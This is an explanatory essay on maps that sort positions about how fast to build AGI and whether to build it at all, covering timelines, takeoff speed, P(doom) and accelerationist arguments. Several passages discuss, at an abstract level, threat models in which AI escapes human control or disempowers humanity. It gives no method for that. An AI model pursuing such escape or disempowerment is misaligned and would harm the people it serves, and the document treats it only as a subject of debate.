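# Maps of positions on how fast to build AGI, and whether to build it at all

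## What these maps sort, and the terms they use

People disagree over how quickly to build AI systems as capable as humans, and over whether to build them at all. Journalists, researchers and campaigners often draw maps of this disagreement, which sort people by their answers to a few questions. An axis is one of these questions and its range of possible answers. Some maps are a single line, and others are charts, lists of camps or quizzes. The maps have also reached general news. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, presented the subject to the audience of the American broadcaster NPR as a contest among many factions. One map divides people into four groups, called accelerationists, variabilists, eventualists and halt advocates.

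### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An AGI could switch from preparing a tax return to solving a physics problem, as an educated person can. AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, are each superhuman in only one domain, so neither is an AGI.

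Beyond that, the definitions differ. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, define AGI as AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a much higher threshold for a survey of AI experts, requiring AI to be better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats AGI as basically here already. People can hold these last two views and still agree about what current models can do, because they mean different things by AGI.

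Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues describe a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Alexander's most demanding version is an AI that, given its own laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year.

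### Timelines, takeoff speed and P(doom)

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. People usually quote a single year, but a careful forecaster considers a range of dates. Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A timeline also depends on which event is being forecast. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses "AI timelines" for the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world, which may come later than the first system able to produce them. Alexander's median estimate is ten years between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

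Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, proposes a concrete measure in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

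On a fast-takeoff view, AI that improves AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, and can then create technologies in months, weeks or days that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, the feedback loop also requires machines to take over the physical side of making AI, so the change is more gradual but still takes only years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk of extinction expect no takeoff at all, and think automated research will only speed progress up modestly or keep it from stalling.

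Cotra also notices that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder kind of AGI in mind, one that would take longer to lead to superintelligence. Two people can therefore give very different dates for AGI and still expect the world to change beyond recognition at about the same time.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%. Amodei's figure includes deliberate misuse of AI by people, so it covers more than the risk of AI escaping control.

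Alexander's estimates give a P(doom) of either 20% or 44%, depending on what counts as doom. Alexander defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross it will want to do so. Alexander gives this 20% as a P(doom). But humanity could also survive and permanently lose its potential, for instance under an abhorrent regime, and Alexander gives that a 30% chance if the first outcome does not occur. Counting both outcomes gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. The essay *Varieties of Doom* complains more generally that the term "doom" conflates several concepts. Its author used to give a P(doom) of 12% in private conversation but did not feel that the number matched any particular belief.

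### When AGI will come, when it should, and what to do now

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Listeners often mistake it for that person's wish about when AGI should arrive, or for the policy they want governments and companies to follow.

An engineer might expect AGI in two years but prefer that it come in fifty. These views are compatible, because one is a prediction and the other is a preference. They also don't determine what the engineer will do. One engineer who holds them might campaign for an international treaty, while another might think a treaty hopeless and take a job testing models for dangerous behaviour at one of the companies that build them.

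Amodei gave a real example at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast. Amodei thought that AI better than humans at everything might be one to two years away, or a little longer. Hassabis forecast five to ten years, and Amodei said he would prefer that: "I wish we had five to 10 years." When the moderator said he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce. To gain time, Amodei recommended ending sales of advanced chips to China.

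Amodei's forecast was one to two years, but he wished for five to ten, and his policy was to keep building while denying rivals the hardware. A listener who heard only the forecast might think he was enthusiastic about speed, or might expect Anthropic to slow down after hearing only the wish. He wanted more time but supported building anyway because of how he believed other countries would behave, which a listener couldn't learn from either timeline. Hassabis also thought a slightly slower pace might be good, and added that it would require coordination.

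Forecasts can also assume a particular policy. Alexander's dates for AGI, including an even chance by 2034, assume no international pause on AI research, a pause being a stop with an intended end. Alexander sees about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return, and nervously supports activism for one. This pause would be closer to a slowdown, with each side monitoring the other's data centres and both limiting training to an agreed rate. It might gain 20 to 50 years.

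Some people think their preferred policy is right whatever the forecast. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that the case for a pause holds whether timelines are short or long, and that most revisions to the dates shouldn't change anyone's mind about it. That is plausible for someone who regards AGI as dangerous whenever it comes, but less plausible for someone who weighs what is lost by stopping early against the time available, since a pause that begins thirty years before the danger sacrifices more than one that begins three years before.

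People who believe AGI is inevitable tend to treat the three matters as one. If nothing can prevent AGI, wanting it to come later seems pointless, and the only policy left is to get there first. *On Inevitability* (2026) argues that the belief is widespread, false about superintelligence, and responsible for much bad discussion. But even someone who accepts inevitability still has choices. Amodei told the Davos audience that the technology had been inevitable since people first worked with fire, then added that "how we handle it is not inevitable."

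### The four labels

An accelerationist wants AGI built as soon as possible, or sooner than it would arrive on the present course. Accelerationists would typically say, "Every year of delay means deaths that AGI could prevent, so we should build it as fast as we can." The title of Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), a hostile review of a book on extinction risk, is an equally confident forecast, but it doesn't specify how fast to build AGI, so someone could agree with it and be content to wait until 2060.

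A variabilist wants development to be fast in some cases and slow or stopped in others, depending on the stage, the kind of system or the conditions. A typical variabilist might say, "Go ahead quickly with AI for medicine, and hold back systems that can improve themselves until we can test them properly." Someone who is happy with a steady, moderate pace throughout, about as fast as today's, does not clearly fit any of the four groups.

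An eventualist wants AGI or superintelligence built one day, but not soon. One of the four answers that Field offered experts in the survey, "Eventually, but not soon", sums up the view. An eventualist may expect AGI within a few years and regret that it is coming so soon.

A halt advocate wants development of the most powerful AI stopped now, temporarily or permanently. A typical demand, from an essay in the magazine Persuasion, is that the United States should "domestically prohibit superintelligence" and work with other countries on an agreement to do the same. Aguirre (2025) would stop earlier, at AGI. The subtitle of *Keep the Future Human* calls for people to "Close the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence" and build something else instead.

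"Accelerationist" is a familiar word in the debate and sometimes an insult. Field lists it with "doomer" as an example of online name-calling. "Variabilist" and "eventualist" are not in common use.

The four definitions cover more than one sort of thing. "Eventualist" describes a wish about the long run and "halt advocate" describes a policy for today, so one person can be both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, is an example. A passage in the online discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a hope that countries will together prevent powerful AGIs for long enough to develop human intelligence augmentation, or some other way for people to become more capable. Smarter successors would then work out how to give AI safe goals. MIRI calls for a halt, but those who share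 this hope still want advanced AI eventually. In a remark that a reader copied into the LessWrong discussion of the same update, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says he no longer believes that present civilisation would solve the problem even with 30 to 50 years of hard work.

### Why people draw the maps

Some map-makers want to help outsiders follow an argument. McQue's guide has pictures of six public figures, including Amodei, Hinton, the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Such a guide works best when readers can match groups to faces, which favours camps over axes because a camp is more likely than a point on a chart to have a spokesman.

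Officials need to know what might happen to their country and which precautions would follow. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, studied expert opinion with national and global security in mind, and sort people by what they expect to happen. According to the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without changing the basic structure of politics and the economy.

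This division is sensible for a defence ministry, since each doctrine implies a different threat, but it is a poor guide to what people want. Of two people who expect dominance, one may conclude that their country must win the race and the other that all countries must call it off. The paper acknowledges that the replacement doctrine includes both people who are highly optimistic about AI's effects and people who are pessimistic, and that many experts hedge between doctrines.

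A survey designer has to offer answers that don't overlap and that a stranger can choose among in a few seconds. The designer must also give everyone the same definition of AGI, as Field did, or the answers will not be comparable. Such a question suits a preference for a single date much better than a variabilist's "it depends", which may need a paragraph of conditions. Someone looking for allies cares less about completeness than about the one disagreement that would break a coalition. This leads to two-camp divisions such as *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, which drew the reply that naming the groups might make them more real.

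Critics also draw maps, and may dispute the assumptions behind the others. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines AGI and superintelligence as hypothetical systems and warns readers against treating them as the inevitable future of AI. The guide objects to talk of far-off catastrophe because it draws attention away from harms that are immediate and harder to count. To a critic who shares this view, an accelerationist and a halt advocate can look similar because both centre the argument on AGI, even though a map of preferred speeds puts them at opposite ends.

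## The questions a map asks, and what each choice leaves out

### A single scale

The simplest map is a line from faster to slower, with each person placed by how quickly they say powerful AI should come. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, has arranged AI worldviews along a line of this kind. Such a map is quick to read and easy to turn into a survey question. It may be enough for a legislator counting likely votes on a bill to slow AI down.

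Most people probably judge "faster" and "slower" against the present course, but that course is itself speeding up. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI gets over three days' worth of research from its own AI agents for each day its human researchers work. Someone who answers "keep the speed as it is" might mean that progress should continue at today's rate, which could require new limits on AI that does AI research. Someone else who gives the same answer might mean that governments should leave the companies alone, in which case progress would probably get faster. Both people would be at the same point on the line, even though they want opposite laws.

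A line also can't show a speed that changes over time. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* judges when to build superintelligence by the effects on people who are already alive, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On a survey with one scale, someone who accepts this advice would have to choose between "faster", which omits the pause, and a point near the middle, which suggests a moderate pace throughout. Finer gradations, such as the 21 steps of one policy poll, wouldn't help, because this person would still have to give a single answer for both stages.

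A map that shows only how fast AGI development should go today puts people who want to stop for ten years at the same point as people who want to stop forever, because both want a speed of zero. A map-maker could separate them by adding "never" beyond "stop" at the slow end, but that scale would mix speed with whether to build AGI at all. Someone who wants to wind development down gradually and never build AGI would then have to choose between "slower" and "never", even though both describe their position, the first for the next few years and the second for the time after that.

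Thierer's line also has a version bent into a horseshoe, which keeps the positions in the same order but brings the two ends close together. Bending the line takes a second dimension, so the horseshoe is a chart with two axes, one of them unlabelled. To read it, one has to work out what the people at the two ends have in common.

From the New World's *The AI Trident* sorts people by how much AI matters to their religious worldview. It groups the most committed accelerationists with the most committed doomers, because both give AI a spiritual significance that a secular observer such as LeCun does not.

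Yudkowsky's career seems to fit a horseshoe better than a straight line. *A guide to the AI tribes*, by Justen, quotes him in about 1998 declaring that "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" was the provisional meaning of life, the singularity being the moment when machine intelligence takes off. By 2023 he was writing in Time magazine that "we need to shut it all down." These positions are at opposite ends of a straight line, but close together on a horseshoe, whose tips nearly meet. In both periods he thought superintelligence would transform everything, but by the second he had lost his confidence that it would turn out well.

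Justen also describes a "horseshoe coalition", but this one joins the ends of a different line, which runs from left to right in party politics. In July 2025, allies of the White House tried to pass a moratorium that would have punished American states for regulating AI. Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. These opponents agreed about the power of states to regulate AI, but they didn't have to agree about how quickly to build AGI, or whether to build it.

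### Charts with two axes

A chart with two labelled axes makes the second question explicit. The physicist Max Tegmark drew an influential one in *Life 3.0* (2017), where he asks when human-level AGI will arrive, if ever, and whether it will be good for humanity. He credits part of the idea to Tim Urban, who had written a two-part introduction to AI for Wait But Why (2015).

The two answers produce four groups:

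- Digital utopians mostly think AGI might come within 20 to 100 years, and they are almost certain that it will be good.
- Techno-skeptics think superhuman AGI is so hard to build that it won't come for hundreds of years, so they find it silly to worry now.
- Members of the beneficial-AI movement think AGI could come this century and that a good outcome is possible but not guaranteed, so they want safety research to start early.
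- Luddites are convinced that the outcome will be bad, and oppose AI.

The chart is most useful for separating the two groups that don't worry. Tegmark's leading utopian is Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued at a party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. One of his main concerns was that paranoia about AI would delay that step. Tegmark's example of a techno-skeptic is Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng also told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk could slow AI progress.

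Page and Ng both disliked the prospect of delay, so a line from faster to slower would put them side by side. But if AGI turned out to be five years away, Ng would lose his reason for not worrying, while Page would be pleased.

Tegmark's chart has no question about what anyone should do, so its beneficial-AI group can include both people who want to pause AI development and people who want to continue it. Either choice is compatible with believing that AGI is possible this century and that its outcome depends on safety work. The movement gained momentum at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. Hassabis was one of the organisers. Eight years later the institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, while Hassabis continued to lead one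 of those laboratories.

Tegmark introduces prominent champions for three schools of thought and says that all three deserve to be taken seriously, but the fourth group, the Luddites, appears only in the figure. In 2017, a well-informed person who expected AGI to end badly and wanted nobody to build it would have fit on the chart only under that insulting label.

Several charts that appeared in 2022 plotted named individuals rather than schools of thought. People called them AI political compasses, after a popular two-axis chart of political opinion. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, drew one that the podcaster Michaël Trazzi edited. Its axes were "AGI when?" and "AGI safe?", close to Tegmark's pair. Scott Alexander reposted Bensinger's chart on Astral Codex Ten that June. He liked it best of those in circulation and agreed with where it placed him.

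Marking a person with a single dot hides how unsure the person is. In Alexander's more recent forecast, the dates by which AGI has a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving are eighteen years apart, but a dot at his median of 2034 would look the same as one for someone certain of 2034.

"AGI safe?" could also mean either "Will AGI be safe if people carry on as they are?" or "Will AGI be safe, given what people will probably do about it?" Suppose two people put the chance of disaster at 10%. One expects AI to be docile whatever happens, while the other expects it to be lethal by default but is fairly confident that governments will agree to a pause in time. They have the same position on the chart, although only the second has a reason to campaign for a pause.

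OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023 by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a different pair of questions, whether AGI would come soon or late and whether takeoff would be slow or fast. Altman reported that many people at the company thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds."

Altman's argument for short timelines depends on a link between the axes, because a late AGI followed by a slow takeoff would give people just as much time to adapt during the takeoff and more time before it. If AI development stopped for ten years while chip factories kept running, the world would accumulate a stock of computing power that AI developers weren't using, which researchers call a compute overhang. When development resumed, companies could use the whole stock at once, so AI might improve in one jump instead of in steps.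 If this is right, a late AGI is more likely to bring a fast takeoff, and the quadrant with long timelines and slow takeoff is hard to reach.

Altman also thought shorter timelines would make coordination easier. Others who have tried to spell out the case add that only a handful of companies, all Western, were working at the frontier in 2023, and that more would join later. They also argue that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can then test their safety methods on very capable systems.

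The four quadrants describe ways the world might turn out, and a company can't simply choose one. It can bring AGI forward by working faster, but takeoff speed depends largely on the technology. A company that hurries towards short timelines and slow takeoff may end up with short timelines and fast takeoff, which leaves the least time. Whether hurrying is wise therefore depends on how strongly a delay would speed up the takeoff, which neither axis shows. One reader of Altman's post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, objected that short timelines help coordination only if companies are trying to coordinate, and thought the release of ChatGPT had made the race worse.

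OpenAI's later statements show how such a chart can become outdated. The Decoder reported that the company no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment but saw it as a continuous process. That makes the two-by-two's axes harder to separate, because the timeline axis ends when AGI arrives and the takeoff axis begins there. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* then raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems able to improve themselves. Fortune reported that in September 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

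This looks like a move from faster to slower on a single scale, but it could be no move at all on the two-by-two, since someone who always wanted AGI early and takeoff slow would start asking for restraint around when takeoff seemed to be starting. Altman had already written in his 2023 post that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". Both readings are possible, and the charts can't show which is right.

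The two-by-two doesn't cover whether to build AGI at all. OpenAI addressed that question elsewhere in the same post, saying it was neither possible nor desirable for society to stop AGI's development forever. These are separate claims, since someone could accept that a permanent stop is impossible and still want one.

### Designs with many questions

Adding questions recovers some of what the charts lose. A five-axis scheme covers whether AI is bad or good for humanity, whether AGI is far or close, whether takeoff will be slow or fast, whether control of AI should be centralised or spread out, and what AI is ultimately for. The last axis has three positions: AI should serve humanity, AI is a part of nature that will succeed humanity, or AI is the creation of a new god. If people choose only between the named positions, the scheme allows 48 profiles (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3).

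The axis about AI's purpose captures something the two-axis charts leave out. Page wanted no delay in large part because he believed digital life should inherit the galaxy, and neither "when" nor "safe" would show that. But none of the five axes is about how fast to build AI, and some have ends that don't quite oppose each other. For example, someone could expect both a "slow takeoff", which here means that reaching AGI will be gradual, and a "fast takeoff", which means that AGI could improve itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or months.

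In 2023, Bensinger replaced axes with probabilities. He thought online arguments about AI had become too concerned with which tribe a person belonged to, so he made a form of twelve statements for people to fill in and share. Several concern what he calls STEM+ AI, which is AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People estimate how likely it is that such AI will exist by 2035, that AIs will be able to disempower humanity within ten years of its creation, and that they will do so. Separating the last two estimates is a clear improvement on the 2022 chart, which could place someone who expects powerful but friendly AI beside someone who expects AI too weak to do harm.

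The form also reveals confusions that a dot would hide. One respondent thought STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100, and another reader took this for a contradiction. The respondent explained that human scientists would improve so much by then that AI would no longer be better than the best of them.

The drawback is that nobody can take in the results at a glance. Even with only five probability bands to choose from, twelve statements allow 5¹², or about 244 million, sets of answers. The form also has no statement about speed. The closest is that never building STEM+ AI would be a huge tragedy. Two people could agree on all twelve statements and still disagree about a pause, perhaps because one of them thinks China would ignore it.

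A list of whole positions is another way to keep the detail. One such list, which its author compiled from about ten years of conversations and reading online, has thirteen theories about AGI. Four of them call for building it quickly, each for a different reason:

- AGI will be wonderful and carries basically no big risks.
- Western countries must build it before China does.
- Without the growth that AI would bring, economies may decline and violence may follow.
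- God would want AGI to go well, so it will.

A scale from faster to slower would put all four together. The author concluded that the disagreements ran along several dimensions, "not one or two."

A list like this preserves people's reasons, but no rule generates its entries, so nobody can tell when it is complete. Readers of the thirteen theories soon proposed a fourteenth, that AGI might cause suffering on an astronomical scale. The entries also overlap. Many people hold two of the theories at once, forecasting that transformative AI has almost no chance of arriving in the next 30 to 100 years and thinking the main priority should be to make sure AI doesn't increase discrimination.

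People's reasons don't reliably show which policies they support, and the reverse is also true. Justen sorts people into tribes, which are groups with shared assumptions and usually shared events, funders or forums. Justen leaves out the "China hawks" because almost everyone in Washington wants to beat China. Some use that aim to argue for strict controls on chip exports, and others for selling American chips freely. Justen also warns that a person's tribe doesn't show exactly what they believe.

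A full list of answers is the safest way to record one person's views. Alexander published his opinions question by question on Astral Codex Ten after someone misinterpreted them. Map-makers who cover more people have to compress their views. Amadori and colleagues reduce expert opinion to three doctrines, and Zvi's *The Three AI Pills* sorts people into four positions by what they think AI will be able to do. In *The AI Compass*, Willison (2026) tried a quiz that turns 29 answers into one of 30 archetypes.

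### Three questions and four labels

A small example shows how much the four labels compress. Suppose that a map-maker asks three questions:

1. What should happen now to the development of the most powerful AI? (Faster, same speed, slower, or stop.)
2. Should people build AGI in the end? (Yes, or never.)
3. What would change your answer to question 1? (Nothing, evidence about safety, or an international agreement.)

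There are 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. A person could answer both "faster" and "never" if they want powerful specialised systems quickly but don't want AGI built. The table applies the four definitions literally, so anyone whose answer depends on evidence or an agreement counts as a variabilist, someone who wants the speed to depend on conditions. The last column covers two combinations in each row, and the column before it covers one.

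| Now | AGI in the end? | Nothing would change the answer | Evidence or an agreement would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Yes | Accelerationist | Accelerationist and variabilist |
| Faster | Never | No label | Variabilist |
| Same | Yes | No label | Variabilist |
| Same | Never | No label | Variabilist |
| Slower | Yes | Eventualist | Eventualist and variabilist |
| Slower | Never | No label | Variabilist |
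| Stop | Yes | Eventualist and halt advocate | Eventualist, halt advocate and variabilist |
| Stop | Never | Halt advocate | Halt advocate and variabilist |

Only 11 of the 24 combinations receive exactly one label. Nine receive two or three, and four receive none. A map-maker who wants one label per person therefore needs a rule for breaking ties. The label "variabilist" covers 16 combinations if it wins every tie and 8 if it loses every tie. These totals don't show how many people hold each combination, and some combinations must be rare, but a survey report could similarly double or halve its count of variabilists by changing the rule, without anyone changing their mind.

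Now take four invented people, who all expect AGI in about 2030.

Rosa, a cancer doctor, answers "faster", "yes" and "nothing" because she thinks AGI will be safe and that patients will die while they wait for it.

Viktor works in a defence ministry. He answers "faster", "yes" and "an international agreement". He thinks AGI is extremely dangerous and wants his own country to have it first, but he would happily stop if rival countries were bound to stop too.

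Ingrid is a computer scientist who answers "stop", "yes" and "evidence about safety". She hopes AGI will one day do everything Rosa expects of it.

Owen, a carpenter, answers "stop", "never" and "nothing", because he thinks people should keep running their own world even if machines could run it better.

Rosa and Viktor both count as accelerationists, but Rosa wants speed because she thinks AGI is safe, while Viktor wants it because he thinks AGI is dangerous. Ingrid and Owen both advocate a halt but want opposite things in the long run. The 2022 chart places people by their views on when AGI will arrive and how safe it will be, so Viktor could easily end up next to Ingrid and far from Rosa.

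Which grouping is more useful depends on the decision. If a parliament voted on stopping AI development in one country alone, the scale from faster to slower would predict the result, with Rosa and Viktor against and Ingrid and Owen in favour. If governments offered an enforceable treaty to stop everywhere, Viktor would change sides and Rosa would be the only one opposed. Of the three questions, only the third has answers that would predict this change.

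Ingrid is both an eventualist and a halt advocate. "Stop" is an answer to the first question and "eventually" to the second, so both labels apply in three of the six combinations that begin with "stop". An eventualist can't consistently want a permanent stop. If a survey made Ingrid choose between "stop now" and "eventually, but not soon", both answers would describe her accurately, and the survey's count of halt advocates would depend partly on which one people like her happened to pick.

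Averages hide another kind of difference. If answers to the first question score 1 for "stop", 2 for "slower", 3 for "same speed" and 4 for "faster", a group of ten in which five people say "stop" and five say "faster" has an average of (5 × 1 + 5 × 4) / 10 = 2.5. A group in which five say "slower" and five say "same speed" has the same average, (5 × 2 + 5 × 3) / 10 = 2.5. A slight slowdown would be close to what everyone in the second group wants, but would satisfy nobody in the first. The average also treats the step from "slower" to "stop" as equal to the step from "same speed" to "slower", though cancelling a company's next model is a much bigger change than delaying it. Publishing the number of people who gave each answer avoids both problems.

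## Accelerationists: the case for building AGI as soon as possible

Rosa and Viktor, the invented doctor and defence official, want AGI quickly for almost opposite reasons, and real accelerationists differ just as much. Some want to help patients who will otherwise die before a cure arrives, some worry about China, and some think the growth of intelligence in the universe is good in itself. An objection that refutes one of these arguments may not apply to the others. People also use the word "accelerationist" loosely, for anyone who opposes new limits on AI and even for AI enthusiasts who want nobody to build AGI.

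### Three meanings of "accelerationist"

Mechanize is the clearest example of accelerationism in the literal sense of wanting AI development to speed up. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded the company to automate the whole economy. Besiroglu told the New York Times that they wanted to "make that happen as fast as possible", a remark that The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* discusses. Mechanize is also trying to speed up AI development. AI developers increasingly train models on simulated tasks whose results a computer can check. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that a shortage of realistic tasks will soon hold this method back, and says the company's immediate goal is to end that shortage.

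Other people are called accelerationists because they oppose a slowdown. In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down. Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Trump regards AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays ahead (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Someone can hold that view without wanting companies to go faster than they already plan to.

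The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made a narrower complaint. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, describes Sacks questioning why AI companies need the government's approval to slow down. Someone who asks this might still be happy for a company to slow down by choice. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, which is why AI company leaders wanted a coordinated slowdown. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, saw agreement forming on the need for one, even at the top of the industry. Ten days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026) described a split.

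Fear of catastrophe can even be a reason to oppose a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argues that people who care only about reducing catastrophic risks should reject the idea, because the most likely versions of a pause would set safety back. A survey with only the question "Do you support a pause?" would group Leicht with Mechanize.

The third use of "accelerationist" covers people who want society to make much more use of present AI or similarly limited tools, but don't want superintelligence. Guy Raveh, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested speeding up tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down the large language models behind chatbots. Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* similarly proposes pausing work on frontier AGI and moving the investment into "tool AI" and defensive systems. Sharpe is a halt advocate by the definitions used here, but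 he might well sound like an accelerationist when discussing AI in hospitals.

Barnett doubts that limited tools could deliver the benefits people want from AGI. He told Raveh that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because other industries had to exist first, including large-scale liquid helium production. Similarly, a better medical AI alone would not cure cancer, because new treatments also need factories, trials and distribution. Barnett expects general-purpose agents to speed up all of these, but he thinks their breadth also makes them dangerous.

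### Lives lost to delay

The most familiar argument for speed is that AGI could benefit people alive today. It could find cures for many diseases, perhaps including ageing, and make billions of people richer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) add in *The future of AI is already written* that it might also end chronic pain. If these benefits are coming, every year of delay means that some people die who would otherwise have lived to receive them. The argument also requires that delay would not make AGI much safer, which is the premise critics most often dispute.

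In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay in AI if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved might die in the meantime.

That figure looks too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or roughly 600 million in a decade. But his conclusion still holds. One percentage point of extinction risk, spread over eight billion people, is equivalent to 80 million deaths, far fewer than the 600 million in a decade. Ten points are equivalent to 800 million deaths, far more than the 60 million in a year. If AGI would prevent every death, and only people now alive count, each year of delay must reduce extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided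 by 8 billion) to break even. Nick Bostrom's model of the best launch date does this kind of calculation in much more detail.

AGI would not prevent every death. Charlie Guthmann, who replied to Barnett on the forum, pointed out that a new drug needs at least about seven years to win approval, so an AGI built in 2030 would do little to change the drugs people take until the early 2040s. But if cures arrive twelve years after AGI whenever it is built, delaying AGI by a year still delays the cures by a year. Guthmann's stronger objection is that many people die from smoking, drinking, obesity or loneliness even though they or their doctors already know the danger. If AGI could prevent only a third of deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.25 points a year, and a delay would be easier to justify.

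Some critics object to calling delay a harm. They argue that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not killed the patients who needed it. An accelerationist can reply that a government ban is more like forcing a surgeon to stop in the middle of an operation. This dispute is about blame, and the number of deaths is the same whichever side is right.

Another reason Mechanize's founders discount delay is that they think full automation will come whatever anyone does. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and his co-founders take such coincidences as a sign that an invention follows soon after its prerequisites, whoever the inventors are. They accept that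 countries have held back nuclear power, but they say this was possible only because coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. Barnett and colleagues admit that barriers can delay a technology, so inevitability alone is no reason to build AGI sooner. The case for hurrying has to rest on the benefits and on how much risk a delay would remove.

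### Barnett's argument from what people can predict

The break-even calculation leaves out people not yet born. Early AGI helps the present generation, but extinction would also prevent all later ones. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread through space could eventually support far more than 10²³ human lives. On that figure, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a billion would save 10¹⁴ lives in expectation, over ten thousand times the present population. Almost any delay that made AGI slightly safer would then be worthwhile.

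Barnett's main answer is that nobody can predict effects on that scale. Housing experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years, and no government would start a devastating war for its expected benefits in a billion years. He thinks AI policy should likewise rely on consequences that people can foresee with some confidence. These are mostly short-term, and he expects them to favour acceleration.

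Barnett also distinguishes AI from an asteroid that could leave the Earth lifeless, because AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive and might build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a replacement catastrophe. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but in his view not the loss of 10²³ future lives that Bostrom had in mind.

Commenters criticised both parts. Guthmann objected that Barnett treats the harms of AI as unknowable and the benefits as nearly certain. Some long-run effects are easier to foresee than others. An observer five million years ago could not have predicted much about a world with humans in it, but might have guessed that humans would become dominant and chimpanzees would decline. Toby Tremlett noted that people could use AI to make a biological weapon before any AI could look after itself. If that weapon killed everyone, the power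 stations would fail and no AI civilisation would follow.

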